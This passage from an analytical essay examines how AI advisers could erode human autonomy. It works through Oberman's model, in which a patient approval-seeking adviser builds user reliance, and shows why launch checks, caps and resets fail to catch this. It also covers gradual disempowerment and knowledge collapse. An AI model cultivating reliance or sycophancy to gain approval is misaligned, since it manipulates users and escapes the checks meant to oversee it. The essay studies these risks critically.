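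Suppose η is 0.01 and reliance does not fade. Reliance starts at 0 and rises to 0.01 after one message. The second message adds 1 percent of the remaining 0.99, which brings reliance to 0.0199. Reliance passes one half after 69 messages. If reliance also fades at a rate δ, it levels off at η/(η + δ) instead of approaching 1. With η at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, it settles at two-thirds.

At the start, when ε is zero, the old argument for oracles is correct, because the adviser can't make the person do anything. But the adviser's messages can change ε.

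### When building reliance pays

In each round, Oberman's adviser receives a reward equal to the user's approval. A plain answer gets the most approval for its content. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful and gets c less. Oberman also assumes an approval bonus of αε, where α is the extra approval a fully reliant user would give, because people who already defer to an adviser may second-guess the same answer less and rate it higher. Building reliance therefore lowers the adviser's reward by c now but increases its bonus in later rounds.

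Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much later approval counts. Each round of delay multiplies the value of approval by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. An adviser with a high γ is patient. With a γ of 0.95, approval 14 rounds ahead is still worth about half as much as approval now.

Take a user who doesn't yet rely on the adviser at all. One reliance-building message raises her reliance by η in the next round, which is worth αηγ to the adviser. By the round after that, a share δ of the increase has faded, so the increase is worth αηγ²(1 − δ). If the relationship never ends, the whole series adds up to αηγ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). The message pays if this sum is greater than c, which is true when γ is above the threshold

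γ* = c/(αη + c(1 − δ))

Oberman proves that an adviser at or below this threshold does best by always giving plain answers. Above it, if reliance doesn't fade, the adviser does best by building reliance first and then stopping, because each further message has less behaviour left to change. A more patient adviser brings reliance closer to 1 before stopping.

In Oberman's main example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and δ is 0. The threshold is 0.1/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 0.909, so an adviser with γ at 0.95 is above it. In an endless relationship, this adviser gains 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19 from its first reliance-building message, nearly twice the 0.1 it loses by sending it. Oberman's formulas imply that the adviser would send 64 such messages in a row and leave reliance at about 47 percent. With γ at 0.99, it would send 229 and leave reliance at about 90 percent.

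### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

Now suppose that reliance goes back to zero at the end of every session. A message sent in the first round of a 15-round session can raise approval only in the other 14 rounds, so the adviser gains

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.0973

This is less than the cost of 0.1. Later messages have even fewer rounds in which to pay off, so the adviser never builds reliance. A 16-round session adds one more term:

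0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁵) = 0.1020

Changing the length of the session, without changing the adviser, gives the first message a small net benefit and so changes the adviser's best policy.

The effect is small in a 16-round session. Only the first message is worth sending, so reliance rises to just 1 percent before the reset, and the adviser's profit is 0.002. Reliance becomes substantial only in much longer sessions. In a 100-round session, by the same arithmetic, the adviser builds reliance for 54 rounds and reaches about 42 percent. The example proves that the length of a relationship can change an adviser's incentives, but adding a sixteenth round would not make a harmless chatbot dangerous.

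Oberman chose these numbers for illustration, and the result depends heavily on them. If each message builds reliance ten times as fast, with η at 0.1 instead of 0.01, building reliance is already advantageous in sessions of three rounds. Until someone measures η, α and c for a real chatbot and its users, developers can't use the model to work out how long a session can safely be.

### What a check, a cap and a reset guarantee

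To compare safeguards, Oberman measures a person's power by what she can guarantee for herself whatever the adviser recommends. In his simplest example, she chooses each round between a hard task she values at 1 and an easy one she values at 0. Alone, she always chooses the hard task. If the adviser always recommends the easy one, she averages 1 − ε per round, where ε is her reliance on the adviser. At 47 percent reliance, she therefore loses 47 percent of what she could have had.

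Her guarantee falls even if the adviser is benign. An adviser that always recommends the hard task does her no harm in practice, but she would follow it just as readily if its advice changed. Oberman counts this as lost control, in line with the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. A surgeon's patient has some protection because she chose someone whose profession sets standards and punishes those who break them. A chatbot user has less if the company can change its model whenever it likes. This difference is one reply to the objection that a patient who trusts a good surgeon is equally exposed and has lost nothing worth protecting.

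Before launch, a developer might confirm that users barely follow the adviser, then check that no message can change their behaviour by more than their current reliance allows. In the model, every message passes this check because reliance, ε, is defined as the most that a message can change what someone does. A message can also build reliance while recommending what the user was going to do anyway, so a search for harmful recommendations would not detect it. Oberman proves that the level of reliance at launch puts no useful limit on the eventual loss, since a patient enough adviser can exceed any limit short of total loss.

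The proof shows only that a low starting level can't rule out a large loss, not that the loss will be large in every case. Having the user approve each answer doesn't help in the model either, because reliance itself increases her approval. Checks that developers repeat during use and act on might do better, but Oberman did not analyse them.

A permanent cap holds ε below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. In the example with the two tasks, a 5 percent cap limits her loss to 5 percent in every round, because one bad choice has no effect on the next. But some choices can't be undone. Suppose she starts in a situation worth 1 per round, and a single step would move her permanently to one worth 0. The adviser recommends that step in every round, and she has a 5 percent chance of taking it, the most the cap allows. After 14 rounds, she is slightly more likely than not to have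 taken it. If her future rounds are discounted by a factor of 0.95 per round, she loses about 9.7 of a possible 20, even though the cap held in every round.

Oberman's general guarantee is rather loose because it allows for such cases. It limits the control a person can lose from any point on to the cap divided by (1 − γ)², while the most that anyone could lose is 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.95, a 1 percent cap limits the loss to 4 out of a possible 20. A 5 percent cap sets the limit at 20, so it guarantees nothing. A cap strict enough to give a strong guarantee would also stop people from following a lot of good advice, as Oberman acknowledges. And unless the cap is very tight, the adviser still has a reason to build reliance up to it.

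It is also unclear who could enforce a cap. The limit has to come from outside the conversation, but the people who impose it may use AI themselves. Oberman sees this as an open problem for society as a whole.

If resets return reliance to zero often enough, as in the 15-round sessions, an adviser that seeks approval has no incentive to build reliance. But a reset doesn't limit reliance within a session. If a trusting user begins each session already following half of the advice, the reset doesn't change that. Resets also don't prevent lasting harm, since each new session gives a badly motivated adviser another chance to push someone into a situation she can't leave.

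Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but ε describes the person, not the software. Deleting a chatbot's record of past conversations doesn't remove the user's habit of trusting it. The model allows some reliance to remain after a reset, but only at a fixed level that earlier sessions did not raise. If the trust an adviser builds on Monday carries over to Tuesday, the adviser can still benefit from it.

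Developers might get closer to the intended effect by changing what training rewards. If training rewarded a system only for what happened within one session, the system would gain nothing from the user's trust in later sessions, however much the user remembered. This extends the rule that Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested for single answers. Breaks from AI work differently, because they give the person's own habits time to change.

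Neither a cap nor a reset undoes what the adviser has already caused. A man who sold his house on an assistant's advice doesn't get it back by trusting the assistant less afterwards. A person's skills may also decline through lack of practice, and neither safeguard would restore them. Oberman acknowledges this but leaves it out of his proofs, which always compare the person with what she could do alone at the start.

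*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models this decline separately. In that model, a person who relies on AI may keep doing well on routine tasks while becoming less able to handle harder or unfamiliar ones. If the driver stopped relying on AI tomorrow, she would be free to choose her own route but might not know how to find one.

### Does reliance work like this?

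Oberman rightly calls his rule for reliance a caricature, because people don't have a single level of reliance. A woman may follow every direction from her phone but ignore a chatbot's advice about her marriage, and an average of the two would describe neither. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, distinguishes reliance on a whole system from reliance on one type of feedback. It also treats relying too little on good advice as a failure, and a cap could make that failure more common.

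Reliance also varies from case to case. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) models an expert who first makes her own decision and then sees a recommendation that contradicts it. Her chance of switching depends on her initial confidence and the confidence the AI reports. A developer could estimate that chance for different kinds of decision, which would be more informative than one number. The general lesson about launch checks would probably still hold, since reliance for each kind of decision could also rise with use. A cap would be harder to design, because 5 percent reliance overall could mean complete reliance in one area of life.

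A more important simplification is that reliance in the model depends only on how strongly messages cultivate it, not on whether the advice is good. Oberman chose this deliberately so that his guarantees would hold for bad advice too. But people presumably rely less on an assistant after it misleads them, as a driver would after being sent into a lake, and the model leaves out this correction. The correction may be weak when errors are hard to see, since Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments showed that people often fail to notice bad advice.

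*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models people who rely more on AI when it seems to do well, and whose own skill changes depending on whether they use it. Small initial differences in skill or reliance can then lead to very different long-run outcomes. Two students of nearly equal ability might use the same honest AI tutor, and one might keep her skill while the other gradually lost it. If so, removing the AI's incentive to encourage reliance would not be enough to prevent reliance from becoming a problem.

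### Complying, ignoring and thinking

The person in Oberman's model either does what the message recommends or acts as if she had not read it. He points out that this omits cases where she uses the message to reach a different decision. For example, a driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route of her own. People use advice this way when they think for themselves, so the omission is serious for anyone interested in autonomy of thought.

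Allowing for this response would partly help the person. Someone who can use the messages as evidence can guarantee herself at least as much as someone who can't, because she can always ignore them. Oberman therefore notes that his figures overstate the loss for a person who reads and reasons well. He has not established whether the amount she can guarantee herself falls steadily as reliance grows.

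But these guarantees assume that a person makes the best possible use of what she reads. Real people may reason from false claims, so an adviser can mislead them even when they don't simply do what it recommends. If a chatbot wrongly tells a man that a motorway is closed, he may decide for himself to avoid it, without having obeyed any recommendation. Reasoning with advice can protect people from a bad adviser or give it another way to influence them, depending on how well they can check what it tells them.

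### Would a chatbot behave like this adviser?

Nobody has shown that any current chatbot plans to increase a user's reliance over many conversations. The adviser in Oberman's model is idealised and works out the best policy for its reward. Training can push a system towards behaviour that earns approval without such planning, but how far depends on what developers reward. If they reward each answer separately, the system's effective patience is low, and Oberman's model predicts plain answers. A company that adjusts its chatbot to keep subscribers for years could itself act as the patient adviser, even if the chatbot plans nothing.

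It may be too optimistic to assume that building reliance lowers approval at first. Oberman links the incentive to sycophancy, but flattery often pleases people immediately. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with a higher risk of distorting beliefs or decisions got more thumbs up than average. If a reliance-building message doesn't lower approval, c and the threshold γ* are both zero. Even an impatient adviser would then build reliance in any session of more than one round. The 15-round result would therefore offer no protection from sycophancy, which is Oberman's own real-world example.

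But the bonus for reliance could be small or absent. A user who depends on a chatbot might become more demanding, or irritated by every mistake. Without the bonus, the adviser has no reason to build reliance, and Oberman's result no longer holds. Researchers could test for the bonus by following the same users over several months and asking them to rate answers of known quality.

An adviser that plans far ahead is not always harmful. *When not to help* (2025) describes a simulated adviser that tries to keep the user engaged, because an engaged user makes better decisions later. The situation switched between familiar and unfamiliar every 20 steps over 100 steps, and the adviser learned to withhold advice when it was familiar. An adviser that never helped produced the worst decisions overall, because users had no support when they needed it. The users were simulated, so the result shows only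 that such a policy is possible. Still, it counts against Oberman's conclusion that the dangerous capability is "persistence", because a system that plans far ahead can also plan to keep people capable. What the system is rewarded for matters at least as much as how long the relationship lasts.

### The person who would otherwise have acted alone

In Oberman's simplest example, the person always makes the right choice when she acts alone, so any departure from that choice is a loss. Few people decide that well or that independently. According to the blog post *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, whether a chatbot does harm depends on what a person would have done without it. The post discusses a study in which chatbots were 49 percent more sycophantic than humans, but those humans were mostly internet strangers and advice columnists. Someone who has quarrelled with her sister would more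 likely ask a close friend, who may take her side even more readily than a chatbot would.

Oberman counts the help an adviser provides, so in his accounting a good adviser can leave a person better off. But he compares having an adviser with having none. If the person would otherwise have followed a friend's advice just as closely, the chatbot has replaced the friend's influence with its own, and she may not rely on advice more than before.

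The model also keeps the person's wants fixed. Oberman mentions the sociologist Steven Lukes's argument that power can work by shaping what people want, so that they have no grievance, but he leaves this form of power for future work. This may be the model's most important omission for independent thinking. If an assistant gradually persuades a woman that the easy task is better, she will choose it even when she acts alone, and ε could be zero.

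Adding changes in values to the model would be difficult. If it measured her life by what she wanted at the start, every change in her values would count as a loss, including those she made for good reasons. If it used her new values, successful manipulation would go undetected. The model would need some test of how her values changed. Christman's test is whether she would have accepted the process had she paid attention to it, and that would be hard to express as a single number.

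### From following advice to thinking for oneself

Oberman's theorems concern whether people follow advice, and connecting this with autonomy of thought requires a separate argument. Relying heavily on a system can be reasonable when a person has good grounds for trusting it. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly argues that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense.

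Low reliance on an AI can also hide a loss of autonomy. In the experiments with slanted writing assistants, opinions shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions. A limit on how often people follow an AI's suggestions would not have protected them.

The connection depends on why reliance grows. In Oberman's model, it grows because of flattery and habit, whether or not the adviser deserves it. If reliance on real chatbots grows this way, users gradually stop examining the reasons for what they do, and so exercise their autonomy less. If it grows mainly because people check the answers and find them good, the same rise in ε reflects sensible trust. To distinguish the two cases, researchers could quietly make an assistant less accurate for some volunteers and see whether their reliance falls. They could also ask people to defend a recommendation they had followed, or to say what would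 make them reject it.

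## Could a society built around AI lose independent thinking while AI stays under control?

A society could lose independent thinking while AI stays under control, because the decline can come from millions of permitted uses, none of which would give a regulator a reason to step in. Nobody has shown that this is happening to a whole society, and much depends on how hard people keep thinking once good answers take almost no effort to get. Oberman's model of growing reliance covers one person and one adviser, and it is harder to say who could limit the adviser's influence when nearly everyone uses AI.

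### The argument and its premises

The argument has five premises:

1. AI supplies most of the information people use and makes or shapes most of their decisions.
2. People who decline to use it fall behind.
3. Schools, employers, courts and governments come to expect judgements that AI has supported.
4. Because most people use the same few systems, the range of views narrows.
5. The people who set the limits on AI form their own judgements with the help of those systems.

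If all five hold, officials may authorise everything that AI systems do while independent thinking declines. No system has to escape, disobey or lie.

The first three premises explain why people would find it hard to stop using AI, but they don't show a loss of independent thinking. Writing also carries much of what people know, people who can't read fall behind, and courts and employers expect documents, yet literate people can think for themselves. The harm has to come from narrower views, from regulators who share them, and from the weaker skills and habits that some trials have found.

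AI systems have hundreds of millions of weekly users, but that figure doesn't measure what share of their decisions involves AI. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, collects signs that this share is growing. Software picks songs and films, the dating app Tinder has tested AI matching that removes the swiping, and 23.1 percent of students in one study said they had ChatGPT draft their assignments. But people are selective about what they delegate. Participants in another study he cites were willing to rely on a chatbot for legal advice about tax, tenancy or traffic, but not about divorce.

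The evidence that those who avoid AI fall behind is mostly reasoning about incentives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) expects firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose to firms that give AI more authority. It also suggests that parts of culture may become inaccessible without AI, much as few people can now deal with the legal system without a lawyer. However, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer-service staff with an AI assistant, then promised to rehire people after finding that service got worse in unusual cases. The trial by Bastani and colleagues showed that whether a student who avoids AI falls behind also depends on whether her school marks her practice work or her unaided exams.

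Chin and colleagues describe organisations that increasingly adopt AI-written plans as their stated objectives. This can continue even though the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, because an official who checks an AI's recommendation is still making an AI-supported judgement.

Only scattered examples support the last premise, too few to show a trend. According to Chin and colleagues, it emerged in 2025 that the American major general William Taylor had consulted ChatGPT on leadership decisions affecting thousands of soldiers. Ministers and regulators also hear from voters, judges, journalists and people whom a system has harmed, and they can check evidence that chatbots didn't produce, such as exam results. The danger would be greater if they used AI to decide which complaints deserved attention. A single overseer may lose skill by relying on AI, but if a whole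 ministry relied on one assistant, its staff could also share the assistant's blind spots, leaving no colleague to notice them.

### How culture could drift away from people

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of how a society might get into this position. They call the process gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but also because the systems need them. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them reasonably willing to cooperate, regardless of its constitution. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this second kind of influence because we have never seen a society without it.

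In one account of culture, ideas, practices and values compete to spread. Some spread because they help people, as a good recipe does, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, all of them have needed people to spread them. This roughly limited the damage, because a practice that ruined the communities that followed it tended to disappear with them. The printing press helped ideas travel further, but people still had to write, read and repeat them. AI systems could eventually do all three, which would allow an idea to thrive without benefiting anyone.

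Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a pattern passing from one AI to another through human culture. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, defensive personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. With a few lines of prompting, other companies' models can now take on the same character. But people still contributed a lot to this process, because they spread Sydney when they found it funny or alarming. Kulveit and colleagues agree that it did little harm.

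Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could test thousands of versions of a message and find the most gripping one long before people learned to distrust it. Societies have slowly learned to recognise spam, online radicalisation and the pull of social media, and the paper compares these lessons to antibodies.

This could happen even if human culture did not decline. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Novelists and songwriters might likewise do excellent work while AI systems determined most of what people read and heard.

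A dissident in a dictatorship may have no influence and still think very independently. But losing influence can weaken independent thinking, because people examine their beliefs with material from their culture. If AI systems select that material for reasons unrelated to anyone's interests, people have less useful material for doing so. It is also hard to tell when a culture has drifted too far. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want, so a population could be content with a culture that its grandparents would have hated. The grandparents' disapproval wouldn't settle the matter either, since earlier generations have hated many changes that were improvements.

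Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which the state, the market and culture might correct one another can also spread damage, as when tobacco companies used their money to influence both laws and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one can also create a weakness in another. If a government decides which AI-made films and news its citizens may see, it may protect them from manipulation, but it also gains great power over how they understand the world, which could easily be worse for independent thinking than the manipulation.

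### The remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose

Their first proposal is to measure the loss. Researchers could track what share of widely read or watched material people create, how common close relationships with AI have become, and how complicated laws are getting. These figures would help test the premises. But the share of human-made material is a poor measure of independent thinking, because it would rise if a person published propaganda and fall if a chatbot explained both sides of a dispute.

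Kulveit and colleagues also propose limiting AI's influence directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to help pay for human participation. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit costs firms, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that refuse to adopt it may grow richer than those that do.

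To strengthen human influence, they suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI output that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. A delegate might represent a nurse in a planning dispute that she has no time to follow. But it might also spare her from forming her own view of the dispute, so it protects her influence better than her thinking. They also call for research into "ecosystem alignment", or how a whole society of people and AI systems could continue to serve human values. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

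### Do people who share an AI think more alike?

Experiments give some support to the premise about narrowing views. In a study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), cited in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), people wrote essays with or without ChatGPT while scalp sensors recorded their brain activity. The essays written with ChatGPT were much more alike. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) report in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that most ChatGPT users could not quote from their own essays afterwards. They also warn that the study was small and short, and that neuroscientists dispute what its brain measurements mean.

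The essays' similarity is consistent with Bhat and colleagues' finding that writers tend to include the topics an assistant suggests. If a million people get the same suggestion, their texts will probably be more alike. But similar essays don't prove similar beliefs. Pupils who have read the same textbook also write similar essays, though some may disagree with what it says.

AI conversation partners may also affect how people use language, a claim for which Kulveit and colleagues cite Hohenstein and colleagues (2023). Researchers can easily count words, so tracking the expressions a chatbot uses most could help show how far its influence reaches. But word use is weak evidence about opinions, because someone can pick up a word like "delve" from a chatbot without adopting the opinions it expresses.

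Market concentration is a further reason for concern. Chin and colleagues report that by late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of the use of language models that businesses build into their own software. They worry that people who now make different mistakes will come to share the mistakes of a few systems. A hundred newspaper editors working separately may each miss a different side of a story, but if they all ask one assistant what they have missed, they may all miss the same side. However, the 88 percent figure covers business software, not what citizens read, and one company's model can give quite different answers under different instructions.

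Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lost the rarer cases in their data, a failure called model collapse. Kallel and El Louadi rightly treat this as only an analogy for how a society that relies on AI text might lose its minority opinions. Unlike a model in training, people have reasons to hold on to a rare opinion, such as pride, experience or the suspicion that they are right.

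### Good advice and shared knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues describe a different danger, in which accurate advice gradually destroys the knowledge a community shares. Their theoretical working paper has not been peer reviewed.

A woman deciding how to invest her savings needs general knowledge, such as what a bond is, and knowledge of her own situation, such as how soon she will need the money. Each makes the other more useful. When she studies, she gains both, and she also adds a little to what her community knows, perhaps by asking a good question in public or explaining bonds to her brother. She doesn't count this benefit to others when she decides how much to study. If an AI tells her which fund to buy, she studies less. She may well be better off, but her small contribution disappears. If everyone does the same, the community's general knowledge shrinks.

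Kallel and El Louadi give a simplified version of the model. Leaving out some detail, the stock of general knowledge changes like this:

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe

G is the stock now, on a scale from 0 to 1, and G′ is the stock in the next period. δ (delta) is the share of knowledge that people forget or that goes out of date, e is the average effort people put into learning, and λ (lambda) is how much that effort adds to the stock. The stock stops changing when losses equal additions, so that δG = λe.

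Suppose a period is a year and both δ and λ are 0.1. If effort is 0.8, the stock settles at 0.8. If AI reduces effort to 0.6, the stock slowly falls to 0.6, which is a decline but not a collapse. A collapse requires effort to depend on the stock. Studying one's own case is less worthwhile when nobody remembers the basics, so suppose people give up entirely once the stock drops below 0.5. If a better AI reduces effort from 0.8 to 0.4, the stock falls towards 0.4 and passes below 0.5 after 14 years. Effort then stops, and the remaining stock shrinks by a tenth every year. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a slightly better AI could turn a modest decline into a collapse.

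Acemoglu and colleagues derive such a tipping point instead of assuming one. If people cut their effort sharply when AI improves, and AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears whatever its starting level, even though the personal advice is good. As AI becomes more accurate, welfare can therefore rise at first and fall later. Kallel and El Louadi complain that people on social media turned this into a claim that AI is mathematically certain to destroy human knowledge. The result depends on how strongly effort responds to accuracy, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate. A doctor, for example, may keep studying even as AI improves, because her profession expects it or because she is curious.

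Other assumptions are open to challenge. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its results about stability. Older people who learned without AI could pass on what they know, but this would only delay a collapse if the young never learned enough to become teachers. The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although Acemoglu and colleagues mention that it has helped design new proteins. In an extension where AI generates some knowledge of its own, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero. That is reassuring for medicine but less so for independent thinking, because a discovery that no human understands doesn't help anyone judge whether an adviser is right.

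The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that in the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions there fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite Lyu and colleagues (2025), who found less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

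These studies show that people contribute less to two public stores of knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and discuss those in public, which could add to public knowledge. Until someone tracks where the effort goes, we can't tell from a quarter fewer questions on one website whether programmers as a group know less.

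Acemoglu and colleagues show that deliberately making AI advice less precise could prevent a collapse. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a temporary moratorium on AI that gives such personal advice, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible. It would also be hard to justify to a patient who received a less accurate diagnosis because of it. Better sharing of what people have learned is a more attractive remedy, because in the model it always raises welfare and makes a collapse less likely. Hospitals could, for instance, publish the reasoning behind difficult diagnoses so that doctors elsewhere could learn from it.

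### A guardian that means well

Kulveit and colleagues worry that society could stop serving human interests. Krook thinks people could lose their autonomy even if AI served those interests perfectly. He imagines an AI that is much more intelligent than any human and always acts for our good. People would hand it more and more decisions, because deciding for themselves would give worse results. Institutions would come to prefer its judgement, and human skills would fade. In the end, humanity would resemble a person under conservatorship, in which a judge puts a guardian in charge of the affairs of someone who can't manage them.

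Krook's main example is the singer Britney Spears. By his account, from 2008 to 2021 her father controlled her money, her work and even whether she could marry, while she continued to tour and perform. The example supports him less than he thinks. Courts treat conservatorship as a last resort for people who can't look after their own interests, and an AI that chose better than we do would not show that we are incapable of choosing. Spears also still had her own opinion of the arrangement, and told the judge that she wanted her life back. She had lost much of her freedom of action but not her autonomy of thought. A better example of the danger would be a ward who didn't complain because her guardian had shaped what she wanted.

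It is also doubtful that such an AI would act in people's interests. If deciding for oneself is part of a good life, a benevolent guardian would hand some decisions back, as good parents do. Krook could reply that nobody has to impose the guardianship. A man might ask the AI what to cook, then which job to take, and then whom to marry, and have a sensible reason each time. An AI that did what he asked each time would still leave him with a life he would not have chosen as a whole. This version is more convincing, but it assumes an AI that is obliging rather than perfectly benevolent.

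Krook also claims that no reward could adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy. He supports this by rebutting the "happy slave" argument. Defenders of slavery in the American South said that enslaved people were happy and that food and shelter made up for their lost freedom. Krook cites Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. This refutes the slaveholders but doesn't establish Krook's claim, because if enslaved people were miserable, their case can't show whether real happiness would have made up for their lost freedom. Krook adds that nobody deprived of freedom can be truly happy, but this rules out the happy slave by definition. Slavery was also wrong because of its violence and forced labour, which a kind guardian would not inflict.

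Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Suppose a mother could save her child's life only by letting an AI make all her decisions from then on. Many parents would agree to this, and it would be strange to tell them they had chosen badly. If humanity could escape extinction only by accepting a guardian, refusing would not preserve its autonomy, because no one would be left to exercise it. The claim is even weaker for partial losses of autonomy. Krook cites an insurance study in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and giving up the steering wheel seems worthwhile for a reduction that large.

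Even given these cases, losing nearly all one's autonomy is very bad and hard to reverse, and it is unusually difficult to judge afterwards whether the benefits were worth the loss. A person who has lived under a guardian for thirty years would have to judge this by values the guardian helped to form. These are strong reasons to avoid making such a trade permanent and to keep practising the old skills, but they don't make every benefit worthless.

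### Rival systems and disagreement

Competition between AI systems could keep views varied. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models systems that gather what people know. Local systems, trained on nearby or specialised data, improved learning in every environment the paper considered. Replacing them with a single global system made learning worse in at least one respect. This result, again theoretical, favours many specialised systems over one that serves everybody.

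Having several AI companies is not enough to keep people's thinking varied if their models learn from much the same text and compete to please the same customers. A sycophantic chatbot, however, doesn't make people think alike, since it leaves socialists and libertarians alike surer of their own views. It could preserve the variety of opinions in a society while leading people to examine their own opinions less. A regulator who measured only variety would miss this problem.

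Some institutions deliberately preserve disagreement. A court hears two lawyers whose job is to contradict each other, and a parliament pays an opposition to find fault with the government. If both lawyers use the same AI, they may overlook the same precedent, but each still has a strong reason to search for what the other has missed. These incentives probably protect independent thinking better than advice to be open-minded, because they don't depend on people noticing gaps in their own views. They work only while a person with some power is willing to listen to the losing side.

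History also gives some grounds for calm. As one objection, Kallel and El Louadi note that people have long raised similar alarms about what new technologies would do to people's minds. Broadcasting seems a particularly good comparison. Many countries once had only one or two television channels, and millions of people watched the same news each evening but still disagreed about politics.

But viewers formed much of their opinion afterwards, in arguments with family and colleagues. A television set did not answer their questions, take part in the argument or write their letters to the newspaper. Kulveit and colleagues' main contrast between AI and earlier technologies is that the earlier ones changed how people took part in culture without replacing them. People also had to work to adapt, for example by teaching children to read and requiring broadcasters to be fair. The record is a good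 reason to doubt predictions of collapse, but it doesn't show that people would have adapted without that work.

### Keeping control of what people value

Chin and colleagues instead argue that humanity doesn't have to control every AI system to stay in control. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A shepherd controls his flock without directing each sheep, because he decides where the sheep should go, has a dog to herd them, and can see when they stray. Similarly, a city could let AI run its food deliveries and still control its food supply, as long as it could decide what it needed, notice a shortage and switch to another supplier.

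This is a sensible correction to the idea that people are safe only if they approve everything an AI does. For independent thinking, however, the difficulty then lies in choosing goals. Chin and colleagues include deciding what one wants in their definition, and they warn that goals can drift in ways that feel authentic to the person. A society might set and achieve all its goals even though those goals came from its AI systems.

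They recommend that organisations let AI set low-level goals, whose results people can check quickly, but only advise on strategic ones. They also suggest that the slowness of bodies such as the United Nations may be an advantage when humanity sets its goals, because it leaves time to see whether a new goal does any good. Slowness does help people to reconsider, but the advisory role is a weaker safeguard, because an AI could influence a board of directors through its advice. Even if it never proposed a goal, it could decide which figures the directors looked at before they chose one.

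### Separating deliberation from competition

People who take time to think can fall behind rivals who don't. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has therefore proposed separating deliberation from competition. Deliberation includes working out what we want, learning from one another and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, winning elections, advertising and fighting wars, and it rewards people for adopting whatever ideas spread best and for handing over control to whichever AI is available first. Christiano hopes that AI systems that reliably do what their users intend could handle the competition, giving people time to deliberate without losing ground. If this worked, people would no longer have to think with AI just to keep up.

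Keeping AI under control and keeping human thinking independent are hard to separate because persuasion can undermine both. Suppose Alice and Bob are discussing how to divide some land, and each has an AI that protects their interests. Bob may give Alice a good argument, or he may use his AI to find the words most likely to wear her down. He could easily defeat an AI that does whatever Alice wants by changing what she wants. Her AI could screen what she hears, but then her deliberation would depend on which arguments it let through.

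Competition also keeps raising new questions about values. An AI that negotiates for a country might be offered a trade deal in return for more surveillance. It would have to ask the citizens, who might have only a few days to answer. Competition sometimes improves thinking, too. A shopkeeper who is wrong about her customers loses money and has to think again. If an AI protected her income whatever she believed, she could stay wrong for much longer.

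A complete separation would also need agreements that let slow thinkers keep their property and political power, and AI systems reliable enough to defend both. Nobody knows how to provide these for a whole society, but smaller versions already exist. In a jury trial, the lawyers compete in open court, and then the jurors discuss the case in private, with no deadline set by either side. This works because the jurors have one question to answer and nobody can gain an advantage over them while they talk. A town could handle a difficult planning decision similarly, by freezing the project for a month while residents chosen by lot discussed it without AI.

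## Do limits on AI use work?

Some limits apply to particular tasks, as when a town keeps AI out of its residents' discussions. Others restrict how long people may use AI, who may use it, or how much a chatbot may remember between conversations. Keeping AI out of certain tasks is the most direct way to preserve people's ability to reason unaided, because they have to practise. Time limits do less, since people can use AI for any task during the hours they are allowed. Recent laws in China and California set time limits mainly to stop people, especially children, from becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots, and they don't restrict most uses of AI at work. The evidence on how well these limits protect independent thinking is mostly indirect.

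### Caps and break reminders

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, covers systems that respond like a human and can meet a person's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires a company that knows a user is a minor to remind her, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

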